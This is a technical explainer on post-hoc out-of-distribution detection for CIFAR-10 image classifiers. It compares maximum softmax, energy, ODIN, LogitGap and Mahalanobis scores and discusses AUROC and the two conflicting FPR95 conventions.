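# Output-based and representation-based out-of-distribution detectors: maximum softmax, energy, nearest-neighbour and ViM compared

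## How out-of-distribution detectors work and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning model learned in training. Inputs that belong to those classes are in-distribution (ID). The task arises wherever an image classifier has a fixed list of labels. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of small colour photographs, has ten labels: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gives every picture one of these labels, even a handwritten 7 or a bottle, because it has no output for "none of these".

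A network's confidence in its top class does not reliably show whether a picture is OOD. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a CIFAR-10 network whose top-class probability was 0.99 for a photographed house number and 1.0 for a genuine CIFAR-10 picture. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average top probability of 91%. But they also found that OOD pictures tend to get lower probabilities than ID pictures do, so the top probability can still be useful for ranking pictures against one another.

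Post-hoc detectors compute a score from an already trained classifier without retraining it or changing its labels. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) cite as advantages that these detectors can be added to an existing system and work with many network designs. Some use the classifier's outputs. Others measure how far a picture's internal features lie from those of the training pictures, and a method called ViM uses both outputs and features.

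A picture is usually defined as OOD if its correct label is not on the classifier's list of classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an enlarged version of the same benchmark, therefore treats a blurry photograph of a dog as ID if "dog" is on the list.

### From picture to score

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. A picture enters as 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. All the layers but the last turn these into 512 numbers, the penultimate features. If $x$ is this feature vector, the last layer computes

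$$l = Wx + b,$$

where $W$ is a table of 10 × 512 weights and $b$ holds ten constants. The ten entries of $l$ are the logits, one raw score per class. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so the "dog" logit is high when the features line up with the weights for "dog". The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}.$$

The probabilities are all positive and add up to one, so the classifier must divide the full probability among the ten classes even when given a bottle that fits none of them well.

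Both steps lose information. Suppose there are only three classes and a picture has logits 5, 2 and 1. Softmax gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. A picture with logits 15, 12 and 11 gets exactly the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If ID pictures tend to have larger logits overall than OOD pictures, a detector that uses only the probabilities cannot use that tendency to tell them apart.

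The step from features to logits loses much more information because it reduces 512 numbers to ten. The feature vector can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that every score computed from the logits alone misses changes in these directions. A bottle could have features unlike those of any training picture and still produce the logits of an ordinary truck. A score that uses only the features, on the other hand, ignores the weights in $W$, which hold what the network learned about telling one class from another.

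The detectors use values from different points along this path. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses the largest final probability and the energy score uses the ten logits, so both are output-based scores. Mahalanobis distance and k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) distance are representation-based scores, which compare the 512 features with those of the training pictures. ViM uses both the features and the logits.

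Each detector reduces its reading to a single number $S$ per picture. Authors differ on whether a high $S$ should mean familiar or strange, but multiplying by −1 switches between the two conventions. Here a high $S$ means familiar, so distances are multiplied by −1. Every detector then accepts a picture as ID if $S \ge \lambda$ and flags it as OOD if $S < \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the threshold.

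The usual way to choose the threshold $\lambda$ requires no OOD images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) set it so that the detector accepts a high share of ID images, typically 95%. With 1,000 ID images that the network did not train on, one would place $\lambda$ so that 950 of their scores lie at or above it. The detector will then reject about one ID image in twenty. The number of OOD images, such as bottles and digits, that it accepts depends on how far their scores overlap with the ID scores, and measuring that overlap requires OOD images.

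### AUROC

The share of correct decisions is a poor way to compare detectors. If 99 pictures in 100 are ID, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel raise this problem and instead use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which has since become the field's main metric.

To draw the curve, one slides the threshold from the highest score to the lowest and plots, at each position, the share of ID pictures accepted against the share of OOD pictures accepted. The area under the curve has a simple meaning. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ID picture scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD picture. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, in *In or Out?* (2023), count equal scores as half:

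$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{ID}} > S_{\text{OOD}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{\text{ID}} = S_{\text{OOD}}).$$

Suppose four ID pictures score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and three OOD pictures score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. There are 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of one ID and one OOD picture. The ID pictures at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all three OOD pictures, the one at 0.6 scores higher than two, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than one. The ID picture therefore scores higher in 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 75%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

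AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare detectors that use different scales, such as a probability and a distance. However, it doesn't measure how far apart the ID and OOD scores are. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) simulated detectors that all reach 100% AUROC. One has a wide gap between ID and OOD scores, so almost any threshold between them works, while another has such a narrow gap that a small error in the threshold would misclassify some inputs.

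AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare OOD pictures are. For example, if 100 of 10,000 pictures are OOD, a detector that accepts 95% of ID pictures and catches 60 of the OOD ones will flag 555 pictures, of which 495 are false alarms. With equal numbers of ID and OOD pictures, the same detector would have the same AUROC, but most of its flags would be correct.

### FPR95 and its two conventions

Most papers also report performance at a single threshold, usually as FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of positive pictures that the detector labels positive, and the false positive rate is the share of negative pictures that it labels positive. Papers differ on whether in-distribution or out-of-distribution pictures count as positive.

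Liu and colleagues treat ID images as positive, as do Sun and colleagues. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images, and FPR95 is the share of OOD images it also accepts. Zhang and colleagues explicitly treat OOD images as positive. They set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of OOD images, and FPR95 is the share of ID images it also flags. Lower is better under both conventions, so readers can't tell from a column of results which one was used.

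The seven scores above give different error rates depending on which class is treated as positive. With so few pictures, "at least 95%" means all of them. Accepting all four ID pictures requires a threshold of 0.4, which also accepts the OOD pictures at 0.7 and 0.5, two out of three or 67%. Catching all three OOD pictures requires a threshold just above 0.7, which also rejects the ID pictures at 0.6 and 0.4, two out of four or 50%. AUROC is 75% either way, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores does not change which pairs are ranked correctly.

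The gap can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Among the simulated detectors of Humblot-Renaux and colleagues are two with an identical AUROC of 84.68%:

| Simulated detector | ID flagged when 95% of OOD is caught | OOD accepted when 95% of ID is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60.8% | 46.5% |
| Second | 46.3% | 80.1% |

The second detector is better under one convention and much worse under the other. These scores are invented to illustrate the point, and real detectors may diverge less. But they show that no general formula can convert one kind of FPR95 into the other.

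Authors do mix up the two conventions. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), a paper on recognising objects at sea, notes that studies cite each other while switching conventions without saying so. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, takes OOD pictures as positive but defines FPR95 at the point where 95% of ID data is correctly classified. Read literally, that definition would give every detector an FPR95 of 5%. The first version of OpenOOD, by Yang and colleagues, took ID as positive, but the benchmark later switched to OOD. An FPR95 from the energy or KNN paper is therefore not comparable with one from OpenOOD v1.5, although AUROC is defined the same way in all of them.

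Accepting 95% of ID images is the more natural starting point for someone who has to run a detector, because it sets one threshold in advance for all inputs. Catching 95% of OOD images requires a different threshold for each OOD dataset, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that in practice no one can tune a threshold to images they have not yet seen.

FPR95 is also an estimate from a finite sample. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) gives its variance at a fixed threshold as $p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is the true rate and $n$ is the number of images. The standard deviation is therefore at most 1.95 percentage points for 655 images and at most 0.53 points for 9,000, the number of ID test images in OpenOOD v1.5. Differences of a few tenths of a point in FPR95 mean little even with 9,000 images.

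### The OpenOOD v1.5 test for CIFAR-10

Before common benchmarks existed, researchers chose their own OOD images. Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern in their choices, which made results hard to compare. Their CIFAR-10 test standardizes the following parts.

| Role | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Training | 50,000 from CIFAR-10 |
| ID test | 9,000 from the CIFAR-10 test set |
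| ID validation | the other 1,000 from the CIFAR-10 test set |
| Near-OOD test | CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (both everyday objects and animals) |
| Far-OOD test | MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures (surface patterns), Places365 (scenes) |
| OOD validation | 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet, covering 20 classes |

Near-OOD pictures closely resemble the training data. The bottle is near-OOD because it is a single object, photographed much like a CIFAR-10 truck. CIFAR-100 is especially hard because its pictures come from the same parent collection as CIFAR-10, so a detector can't rely much on differences in sharpness, colour or framing. Far-OOD pictures, such as the handwritten 7, differ in both subject and these low-level properties, and Zhang and colleagues expect them to be easier to detect. They report one AUROC for each group, the unweighted average over its datasets, so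 MNIST and Places365 count equally in the far-OOD figure whatever their size.

Some pictures in these collections show things that CIFAR-10 has a label for, such as trucks. A detector that accepts a picture of a truck is correct, but the test would count it as a mistake. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed 1,203 pictures from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. The first version of OpenOOD leaves out 1,207 pictures from Tiny ImageNet instead of 1,203. It also uses FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) where v1.5 uses SVHN, so far-OOD averages from the two versions are not interchangeable.

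Zhang and colleagues train the classifier three times and report the mean and spread, whereas the first version used a single run. The OpenOOD project page offers all three trained networks for download, so later authors can test a new score on the same features. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same test with the same removals. *ICONIC-444* (2026) criticizes tests of this scale for low resolution, limited diversity and contamination by ID content. The removals at least partly address the contamination, but the other two problems can't be fixed while the test uses images 32 pixels wide and has only ten classes.

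Many detectors have settings that must be chosen, such as the $k$ in k-nearest neighbours, and the validation pictures are used to choose them. Several earlier authors chose these settings using the test pictures themselves, which makes a detector look better than it would on new pictures. OpenOOD v1.5 instead tests each detector with the setting that gave the best AUROC on the validation pictures, whose classes do not overlap with the test classes. This makes the comparison between families fairer, because tuning on the test data might help KNN and ViM but could not help MSP, which has no setting to tune. However, the OOD validation pictures come from Tiny ImageNet, which also supplies half of the near-OOD test, so tuning still uses that collection's style of picture, though not its test classes.

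## Scores read from the classifier's outputs: maximum softmax and energy

Output-based scores use values the classifier already computes, so most of them add almost no running time and need no access to the training images. In the benchmarks in *CORE* (2026), they were also the most consistent kind of detector across network architectures. The usual baseline is the maximum softmax probability. Maximum logit and the energy score came later, as attempts to use information that softmax removes.

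### Maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP in 2016 for finding both pictures that the classifier labels wrongly and pictures that are OOD. The score is the largest of the softmax probabilities:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i p_i.$$

Their CIFAR-10 classifier was a wide residual network (a relative of ResNet with more channels per layer) that mislabelled about 5% of the test pictures. MSP separated CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%, and from random noise with 97%. The network still gave the OOD pictures high top probabilities, averaging 72% for scenes and 77% for noise, where an even split over ten classes would give 10%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed this to the exponential in softmax, which turns a small lead into a large one. If nine logits are equal and the tenth is 3 higher, its class gets 69% of the probability, and if it is 5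 higher, its class gets 94%. MSP works as a detector despite this because most ID pictures get even higher top probabilities.

In the same paper, an extra module trained on the internal representations of a digit classifier, with blurred, rotated and noisy digits as example anomalies, outperformed MSP. Average AUROC over five OOD sets rose from 93% for MSP to 100%. The module needs training, so it isn't a post-hoc detector, but the result suggests that the top probability leaves out much of what a network computes about an unusual image.

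MSP can also be low for an ID image that is hard to label, such as a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that output-based scores in general measure uncertainty about which ID label fits, whereas a detector should determine whether any of them does.

### Maximum logit and the energy score

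Doubt between similar labels becomes a bigger problem as the number of classes grows. Suppose a classifier knows hundreds of dog breeds, and a photograph gives two similar breeds a logit of 12 each and every other class far less. Softmax gives the two breeds about 50% each, so MSP is low, although both logits may be as high as those of any familiar picture. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, therefore proposed using the largest logit itself:

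$$S_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_i l_i.$$

With Places365 as the training set, average AUROC rose from 76.0% for MSP to 85.8% for maximum logit. With ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand object classes, it rose from 85.2% to 87.2%. With CIFAR-10, whose ten classes overlap little, it barely changed, from 90.08% to 90.22%.

The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses all the logits:

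$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_j e^{l_j}.$$

The negative of the energy score is the free energy, a term from thermodynamics, so a familiar picture should have low free energy and a high energy score. The largest logit dominates the sum of exponentials used to compute the score. With ten classes, the energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, and the two are almost equal when one logit is much larger than the rest.

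MSP, maximum logit and energy are tied together by a short derivation. MSP is the largest exponentiated logit divided by the sum of them all,

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \frac{e^{\max_i l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}},$$

and taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}} = S_{\text{max}} - S_{\text{energy}}.$$

In a two-class classifier, logits of 11 and 4 give a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.9991, and so do logits of 7 and 0, because the logits differ by 7 in both cases. The energy scores are about 11 and 7. The log of MSP is the largest logit minus the energy score, so the overall height of the logits cancels out.

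The same is true of the real pair of pictures from Liu and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 picture had a top probability of 1.0 and an energy score of 11.19, and the house number had a top probability of 0.99 and an energy score of 7.11. By the equation above, their maximum logits must have been about 11.2 and 7.1, so maximum logit would have separated them just as well.

Liu and colleagues conclude from the equation that MSP is a biased score. Maximum logit and energy both tend to be higher for ID pictures, and subtracting one from the other removes much of what they have in common. *ETran* (2023), which uses energy to choose between pretrained networks, repeats the argument. MSP therefore discards information about how high the logits are. Only experiments can determine how well that information separates ID from OOD pictures, and so whether losing it matters.

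### Does the energy score follow the density of the data?

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for preferring energy. They describe it as aligned with the probability density of the data, which MSP is not. Pictures of a kind common in the training distribution should therefore get high energy scores, and rare kinds low ones.

The defence of this claim starts by turning the energy score into a density:

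$$p_{\text{model}}(x) = \frac{e^{S_{\text{energy}}(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the total equal to one. Since $Z$ is the same for every picture, ranking pictures by energy is the same as ranking them by $p_{\text{model}}$. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) states this as a proposition about the "model-implied data density".

The algebra is correct, but it holds by construction. One could replace the energy score with a picture's average brightness and obtain a density that brightness tracks perfectly. The defenders still need to show that $p_{\text{model}}$ resembles the distribution the real pictures came from. In *FEVER-OOD*, Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024) more cautiously describe the sum inside the logarithm as an unnormalised probability that gives an idea of the likelihood.

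Liu and colleagues look to training for the missing link. Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for a picture with correct class $y$ is

$$-\log p_y = S_{\text{energy}} - l_y.$$

Suppose a classifier gives a picture's correct class a probability of 0.7 and two other classes 0.2 and 0.1. In units of the step size, a small gradient step raises the correct logit by 0.3 and lowers the others by 0.2 and 0.1. The energy score rises by about 0.16 because it depends most on the correct logit. Liu and colleagues say that training therefore tends to lower the free energy of the training pictures.

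However, cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so the loss alone does not determine the energy. Adding 5 to every logit of a picture raises both the energy score and $l_y$ by 5 and leaves the loss unchanged. The added amount could even differ from picture to picture. Two networks could therefore give identical probabilities, and so identical losses, for every possible picture while ranking the pictures by energy in completely different orders.

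*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) makes this objection with an explicit example. Li was also one of the creators of the energy score. In a one-dimensional version, suppose ID data form two equally common clusters around $-2$ and $2$, each with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect classifier could use the logits $-\frac{1}{2}(x-2)^2$ and $-\frac{1}{2}(x+2)^2$, and its energy score would equal the log of the true density plus a constant. But it could equally well use $2x-2$ and $-2x-2$, which a single linear layer can compute. These are the same logits with $\frac{1}{2}x^2$ added to both, so every probability stays the same.

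| Position $x$ | Energy, squared-distance logits | Energy, linear logits | MSP, both classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (between the clusters) | −1.3 | −1.3 | 0.50 |
| 2 (centre of a cluster) | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.9997 |
| 10 (far from all the data) | −32.0 | 18.0 | 1.0000 |

There are almost no ID data at $x = 10$. The squared-distance logits give that point a very low energy score, while the linear logits give it the highest energy score in the table. MSP wrongly treats the point as ID with either classifier.

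Ordinary training limits how far the logits can drift, though the limit doesn't come from the loss. The gradient raises the correct logit by as much as it lowers all the others together, so its updates don't change the sum of the ten rows of $W$. Most training recipes also shrink all the weights slightly at each step, which pulls that sum towards zero. The average of the ten logits is then nearly the same for every picture. But a constant average doesn't make energy follow the density. The linear logits in the table average $-2$ at every $x$, and their energy still doesn't follow it. When the average is nearly constant, the energy score mostly reflects how far the top logit rises above it. That may well be useful for detection, but it is closer to a measure of confidence than to a density.

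*TriScore* (2026) describes a related problem with individual classes. Training can give some classes higher logits than others even when the evidence in an image is no stronger, so raw energy reflects the network's bias towards those classes as well as the evidence in the image. To correct for this, the method subtracts each class's average ID logit before computing the energy.

The experiments give the density explanation only limited support. Liu and colleagues compared their energy score with JEM, a classifier that uses the same log-sum-exp formula but is explicitly trained to fit the density of the pictures. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, JEM's density score had an AUROC of 67%, MSP from the same network had 89%, and the energy score of an ordinary classifier had 91%. The last comparison is loose because the ordinary classifier was a different network. Still, if energy worked because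 it follows the density, one would expect a network trained to model the density to do better.

Morteza and Li replaced the logits with squared distances from the class means, which gives a score that does follow the density of the features if each class forms a Gaussian cloud. On the six OOD sets that Liu and colleagues had used for CIFAR-10, its average AUROC was 93.23%, against 91.88% for energy, but its FPR95 was worse, at 37.21% against 33.01%. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, it was clearly better than energy on both measures, so a closer link to density can help.

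Li and colleagues argue that even the exact ID density is the wrong quantity to score by, because the best possible detector would compare how likely a picture is under the OOD distribution with how likely it is under the ID distribution. In their example, ID values follow a normal distribution around 0 and OOD values one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring by the true ID density gives $-3$ and 3 the same score, although OOD values almost never fall near $-3$. This yields an AUROC of 85.5%, while treating lower values as more familiar yields 92.1%. A real detector can't make use of this, because nobody knows the OOD distribution in advance, and density may be a reasonable substitute. Still, even a sound proof that energy aligns with density would not establish that energy is the best score.

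### The 2020 comparison on CIFAR-10

The stronger case for energy is experimental. Liu and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and computed MSP and energy from the same logits for six OOD sets. They calculated FPR95 with ID images as the positive class. The OOD sets include the scene collections iSUN and LSUN, with LSUN used twice, once cropped and once resized.

| OOD pictures | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
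|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 56.03 | 33.68 | 89.83 | 92.62 |
| Places365 | 59.48 | 40.14 | 88.20 | 89.89 |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80 | 8.26 | 95.65 | 98.35 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15 | 27.58 | 91.37 | 94.24 |
| Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 88.50 | 85.22 |
| SVHN | 48.49 | 35.59 | 91.89 | 90.96 |
| Average | 51.04 | 33.01 | 90.90 | 91.88 |

FPR95 fell on all six sets, by 18 percentage points on average. AUROC rose by only one point on average. It rose on the four sets of scenes but fell on Textures and SVHN, so the average depends partly on the choice of OOD images. None of the six is a near-OOD set like CIFAR-100.

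Both results can be true because FPR95 describes a single threshold, while AUROC covers all thresholds. In a test with 20 ID pictures and 10 OOD pictures, accepting 95% of the ID pictures means accepting the 19 highest-scoring ID pictures.

- With one detector, five OOD pictures score just above the 19th ID picture and the other five score below every ID picture. FPR95 is 50%. Each of the five outranks only two ID pictures, so the detector gets 10 of the 200 pairs wrong and has an AUROC of 95%.
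- With another, only three OOD pictures pass the threshold, but each of them outranks ten ID pictures. FPR95 is 30%. The detector gets 30 pairs wrong and has an AUROC of 85%.

Something similar must have happened on Textures. AUROC equals 100% minus the average share of OOD pictures accepted across all levels of ID acceptance. For Textures, that average rose from 11.5% with MSP to 14.8% with energy. Thresholds looser than the 95% point can explain at most about 2 of those 3.3 points, because they make up only a twentieth of the average and MSP already accepts 59% of the Textures pictures at the 95% point. Energy must therefore do worse at some stricter thresholds, so some textures have higher energy scores than many CIFAR-10 pictures.

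The large fall in FPR95 is probably related to how MSP scores are distributed. Liu and colleagues' plots show that MSP scores cluster at high values for both ID and OOD images, whereas energy scores spread out smoothly. An MSP threshold that accepts 95% of ID images must be low enough to include those the network classifies with low confidence, and a threshold that low also accepts about half of the OOD images.

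The area chair who accepted Liu and colleagues' paper encouraged tests on more network designs. A later test was less favourable to energy. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. Energy's average AUROC was again slightly higher than MSP's, at 90.00% against 89.83%, but its FPR95 was much worse, at 48.25% against 37.17%. Maximum logit was almost identical to energy on both measures, as expected with only ten classes.

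Some of this reversal may come from the definition of FPR95. Liang, Hou and colleagues define it in one place as the share of OOD pictures accepted, but elsewhere describe the false positive rate as the chance of mistaking an ID picture for OOD. They also follow the OpenOOD protocol, whose current version uses the second definition. The network and the OOD pictures also differ from those used in 2020, and the published averages don't show which change matters most. The small gain in AUROC is the safer finding because it appears in both studies, while the 18-point fall in FPR95 should not be taken as a general property of energy.

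Liu and colleagues got a much larger improvement by fine-tuning the network with an extra loss that penalises low energy scores on ID pictures and high ones on a large collection of outlier pictures. Average FPR95 fell from 33.01% to 3.32%. Although this is no longer post-hoc detection, the result fits the objection above, since cross-entropy leaves the energy score partly undetermined and a loss that acts on it directly can shape it much better.

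### Temperature scaling and ODIN

Another way to get more out of the logits is to divide them by a number $T$, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{l_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/T}}.$$

Networks train with a temperature of $T = 1$. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even without changing which class comes first, but it can change how pictures rank by top probability. Suppose a photograph of a dog has logits of 6 for dog, 5 for cat and −5 for truck, and an OOD picture has logits of 4, 2 and 2. At $T = 1$ their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79, so the OOD picture looks more familiar. At $T = 1000$ they are 0.3347 and 0.3338, so the dog photograph scores higher.

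Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) explain why in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. At high temperatures the ranking depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the rest. The dog's gaps are 1 and 11, which average 6, while the OOD picture's are both 2. At $T = 1$ the second-highest logit counts for far more than the lower ones, so the dog's high logit for cat lowers its score. They found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-10, where an image of a dog had a dog logit close to its cat logit and far above its vehicle logits.

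The ODIN detector combines a high softmax temperature with a small change to the picture. It computes how the top probability responds to each pixel value, then moves every value by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises that probability. The probability usually responds more strongly for ID pictures, so their scores rise more and the gap to OOD pictures widens. This requires a backward pass and a second forward pass for each picture.

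With a DenseNet, another type of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures, ODIN lowered FPR95 from 34.7% for MSP to 4.3%. With a wide residual network, FPR95 fell less, from 38.9% to 23.4%. Liang, Li and Srikant chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 held-out pictures from each OOD set, an advantage that a deployed detector wouldn't have, although they report that the choice of tuning pictures made little difference. ODIN did less well in later comparisons. In the 2020 test by Liu and colleagues, its average FPR95 was 35.71%, slightly worse than energy, which needed no tuning. In the ResNet-50 test, its AUROC was 86.26%, below that of plain MSP.

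Liu and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000 for the energy score and found that higher ones made ID and OOD pictures harder to tell apart. This may be because $T \log \sum_j e^{l_j/T}$ approaches the average logit plus a constant as $T$ grows, and the average logit differs little between pictures. At high temperatures, MSP therefore depends on the gap between the top logit and the average, while energy depends only on the average.

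### The gap between the top logit and the rest

LogitGap, the method that Liang, Hou and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses that gap directly. With the $K$ logits sorted from highest to lowest as $l_{(1)}, \dots, l_{(K)}$, the score is

$$S_{\text{gap}}(x) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K}\left(l_{(1)} - l_{(j)}\right).$$

This same quantity appeared in the ODIN analysis eight years earlier, but the version that keeps only the top $N$ logits is new. It drops the lowest logits because they overlap heavily between ID and OOD images and add noise. By default, $N$ is 20% of the number of classes. If the CIFAR-10 experiments used this default, only two logits remain and the score is the top logit minus the second.

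On the ResNet-50, LogitGap had an average AUROC of 90.62% and an average FPR95 of 34.91%. It beat MSP on both measures for all six OOD sets, though by less than one point of AUROC on each. Energy did better than LogitGap on MNIST, with an AUROC of 94.32% against 93.44%. The paper also proves that LogitGap's false positive rate is no higher than MSP's when the temperature in MSP exceeds $2(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes the temperature must exceed 18, so the theorem doesn't cover ordinary MSP, where $T = 1$.

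LogitGap improves on MSP even though it also ignores the overall height of the logits, which the energy score was meant to restore. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the gaps unchanged, so neither LogitGap nor MSP can distinguish logits of 11 and 4 from logits of 7 and 0. Energy and maximum logit can, yet LogitGap did better on average than both. On this network at least, the overall height of the logits seems to matter less than we would expect from the argument for energy. Researchers still disagree about how best to use the lower logits. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) tested ATLI on ImageNet-1K in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*. ATLI combines the maximum logit with a few other high logits, choosing how many separately for each network, and it reduced FPR95 by 6.73% compared with maximum logit alone.

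## Mahalanobis distance: how far features lie from each class

A Mahalanobis detector uses the 512 penultimate features rather than the model's outputs. It records where each class's training pictures lie in feature space and how they spread, then measures how far a new picture lies from the nearest class in units of that spread.

### From class means to a score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the detector. For CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

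1. Average the features of the training pictures in each class $c$. This gives ten class means $\mu_c$, each a list of 512 numbers.
2. Subtract from each training picture's features $x_i$ the mean of its own class $y_i$, and pool all $N = 50{,}000$ differences to estimate one covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(x_i-\mu_c)(x_i-\mu_c)^\top.$$

3. For a new picture with features $x$, compute the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:

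$$d_c^2(x) = (x-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_c), \qquad S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c d_c^2(x).$$

The covariance matrix contains the variance of each feature within a class and how strongly each pair of features varies together. It has 131,328 distinct entries, so pooling the ten classes gives a much steadier estimate than fitting a separate matrix to each class's 5,000 pictures.

Suppose there are only two features and a class has its mean at (10, 10). Both features have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4, so they usually rise and fall together:

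$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 4\\ 4 & 5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix}5 & -4\\ -4 & 5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The points (13, 13) and (13, 7) are both about 4.2 units from the mean in ordinary distance. The first differs from the mean by (3, 3), which gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of (45 − 72 + 45)/9 = 2. The second differs by (3, −3), which gives (45 + 72 + 45)/9 = 18. The second distance is larger because very few members of the class have one high feature and one low, while many have two high features. If the class is Gaussian, a threshold that accepts 95% of its members is near −6, so the detector accepts the first point and flags the second.

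The score is also a likelihood, provided that each class forms a Gaussian cloud with covariance $\Sigma$. The log density of class $c$ at $x$ is then

$$\log p_c(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}d_c^2(x) + \text{constant}.$$

The constant depends only on $\Sigma$, so it is the same for every class and every picture. Ranking pictures by distance to the nearest mean is therefore the same as ranking them by their density under the class that fits them best. In the example, the density at (13, 13) is about 3,000 ($e^8$) times the density at (13, 7).

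Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussians by a link to softmax. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the term $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$ is the same for every class and cancels in Bayes' rule. The class probabilities are then an ordinary softmax over linear logits, with $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ as the weights for class $c$. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest that the features of a softmax classifier might follow such Gaussians. However, many other distributions lead to the same softmax, because any factor common to all classes cancels, so the derivation shows only that the assumption is possible. As further support, they labelled images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and got about the same accuracy as the softmax layer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

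### The original multi-layer detector

The full detector of Lee and colleagues adds two steps. It first makes a small change to the image, as ODIN does, of size $\varepsilon$ and in the direction that brings the features closer to the nearest class mean. It also repeats the calculation at the end of every block of the network, with separate means and a separate covariance matrix for each block. Each channel of a hidden layer is a grid of values, which the method averages to a single number. The final score is a weighted sum of the layer scores.

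With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN as the OOD set and ID pictures as the positive class, the results were as follows.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.88 | 67.53 |
| ODIN | 96.65 | 13.45 |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate features only | 93.92 | 45.49 |
| with altered pictures | 98.30 | 7.74 |
| with several layers | 98.37 | 8.55 |
| with both | 99.14 | 3.58 |

Most of the fall in FPR95 comes from the additions, and both need tuning. Lee and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ and the layer weights using 1,000 ID pictures and 1,000 from the same OOD collection that they tested on. When they replaced the OOD pictures with adversarial ones (ID pictures changed slightly to mislead the classifier), FPR95 on SVHN rose from 3.6% to 24.2%. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, AUROC on LSUN scenes fell from 98.2% to 82.3%.

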